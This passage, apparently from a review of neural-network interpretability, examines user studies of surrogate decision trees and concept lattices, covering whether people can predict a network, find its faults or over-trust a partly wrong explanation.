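|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6% | 61.9% | 82.5% | 89.6% | 80.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 84.4% | 93.9% |

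The trees' average fidelity was between 96.5% and 97.5%, so people in the read-only group could have scored about 97% by following the tree exactly. They scored between 61.9% and 77.1%. On house prices, the tree made almost no difference. Evidently, a small tree with high fidelity is not enough for people to predict a network well.

The design of the experiment probably made this harder. Before each task, participants learned a guideline rule based on one part of the data. The network in the read-only group had learned from a different part and was right on only 49.5% of cases like those behind the guideline. Participants may have relied on the guideline or their own beliefs where the tree contradicted them. One participant objected that the tree gave a house a low price for having more bedrooms. The animal trees involved no such conflict, which may be why people read them much more accurately.

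The two editing groups predicted much better, but they were predicting different networks, which their own rules had shaped. One participant explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to active learning, since people remember material better when they produce it themselves. Their experiment can't separate this effect from the simpler advantage of predicting a network shaped by one's own rules. To separate them, one could have people write rules and then predict a network that those rules had not changed.

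Editing also changed how well the networks worked:

| Group | Accuracy on data like the original training data | Accuracy on data like the guideline's | Average editing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% | none |
| Edit | 59.8% | 71.4% | 7.2 minutes |
| CoExplain | 69.9% | 75.7% | 3.4 minutes |

People who edited without help understood their network better than the read-only group did, but the network was 19 percentage points less accurate on its original kind of data. CoExplain recovered about half of this loss and took less than half the time.

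### Finding faults

Wan and colleagues' survey is still the most direct test of whether people can find a network's mistakes with the help of a decision tree. Participants tried to pick out the image that the network had got wrong, and they did only slightly better than guessing.

Participants in Piltaver and colleagues' study did much better at checking a tree against a statement, which is one way to find a rule that conflicts with known facts. But the experimenters supplied the statement, while someone inspecting a real network also has to think of what to check. Searching for an unusual property is closer to this situation, and the share of correct answers on that task fell to 72.8%.

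In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the edited networks' accuracy on the guideline's kind of data rose by more than 20 percentage points, but this does not necessarily show that people repaired faults they had found. Participants started from the guideline rule when they wrote their own, so they could bring the network closer to the guideline by leaving most of that rule unchanged, without finding anything wrong in a tree that described the original network.

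### Trust in a tree that is partly wrong

A readable tree could lead people to believe a false account of the network, but none of these experiments varied fidelity enough to test this. Chen and colleagues found no clear link between a tree's fidelity and how well people edited it, but the fidelity was always high. At 97% fidelity, a tree and its network disagree on an average of 0.6 cases out of 20, so many participants would never have seen a disagreement. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the test with heavily pruned trees. Qian and colleagues' trust ratings can't be used to test this either, because they concern a single tree.

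In Wan and colleagues' survey, people preferred the tree's explanation even more often when the answer it supported was wrong, which is an indirect sign of misplaced trust. That tree was part of the network's decision, not a surrogate, but a convincing surrogate could have the same effect.

People also seem to judge rules partly by how sensible they sound. In a preliminary study by Chen and colleagues, 14 people wrote rules after seeing a more accurate set, and most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning. Readers might therefore prefer a surrogate that leaves out a network's strangest behaviour over a faithful one.

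In the main experiment, participants accepted 89.74% of CoExplain's suggested edits. They may have done so because the suggestions were good or because they deferred too much to the program. One participant didn't insist on keeping their own structure because they expected the program to produce a better one.

The read-only group is a counterexample, because having a readable tree did not make its members think they understood the network. They predicted the network's decisions poorly and rated their understanding of them at only 0.31 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. The two editing groups gave average ratings of 1.69 and 1.36.

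A proper test would fit several trees of similar size but different fidelity to the same network. Participants would predict the network's output in cases where it disagrees with the tree, and say how confident they are. If they confidently gave the tree's answer, their trust would be misplaced. It would also help to ask participants what they can't learn from the tree. An online study of 200 people by Xuan, Small and colleagues examined whether participants recognised both the information that an explanation gave and the information that it lacked.

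### Whether novices can read line diagrams

Tests of concept lattices with human readers have used email software. In *Concept lattices for information visualization*, Eklund, Ducrou and Brawn (2004) studied Mail-Sleuth, a program that displays a person's email as line diagrams, the usual way to draw a concept lattice. They found no earlier evidence on whether people new to FCA could read these diagrams. After their own evaluation with users, they concluded that novices can read them "with some adjustments".

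Domingo and Eklund (2005), in *Evaluation of concept lattices in a web-based mail browser*, followed this with a usability study of a web version, Mail-Strainer. They studied 16 university students to learn how easily people without training in FCA can read a lattice. They remark that researchers had done little to test the common claim that lattices help people understand how information is structured.

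Finding a message requires only part of what a reader would need to explain a classifier. A line diagram usually shows each attribute's name once, next to the most general formal concept that has it. A reader finds an object's attributes by starting at the object's circle and following the lines upwards. In the diagram for the two-of-three unit, the lines from the input 110 lead up to a, b and "yes". Following lines in this way resembles looking up what a message is about.

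Reading a rule takes more steps. To see that a and b imply "yes", a reader has to find the highest circle below both a and b, then check that lines lead up from it to "yes". Someone could use the email program successfully without knowing how to do this.

No published experiment appears to have tested a lattice on people as an explanation of a neural network. The email studies suggest that small diagrams with familiar attributes are readable, but they don't show whether a lattice helps anyone predict a network's behavior or find its faults. They show even less about lattices of unnamed neurons. Such a lattice can have more than 100,000 formal concepts for a layer of only 16 neurons.

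A comparison with trees could start with cases where information is missing, because a lattice should have an advantage there. In the two-of-three unit described earlier, b and c can be enough to determine the answer from the lattice even when a, which the tree tests first, is unknown. Researchers could give readers of trees and readers of lattices the same incomplete cases and measure how quickly and accurately they predict the network's answer.
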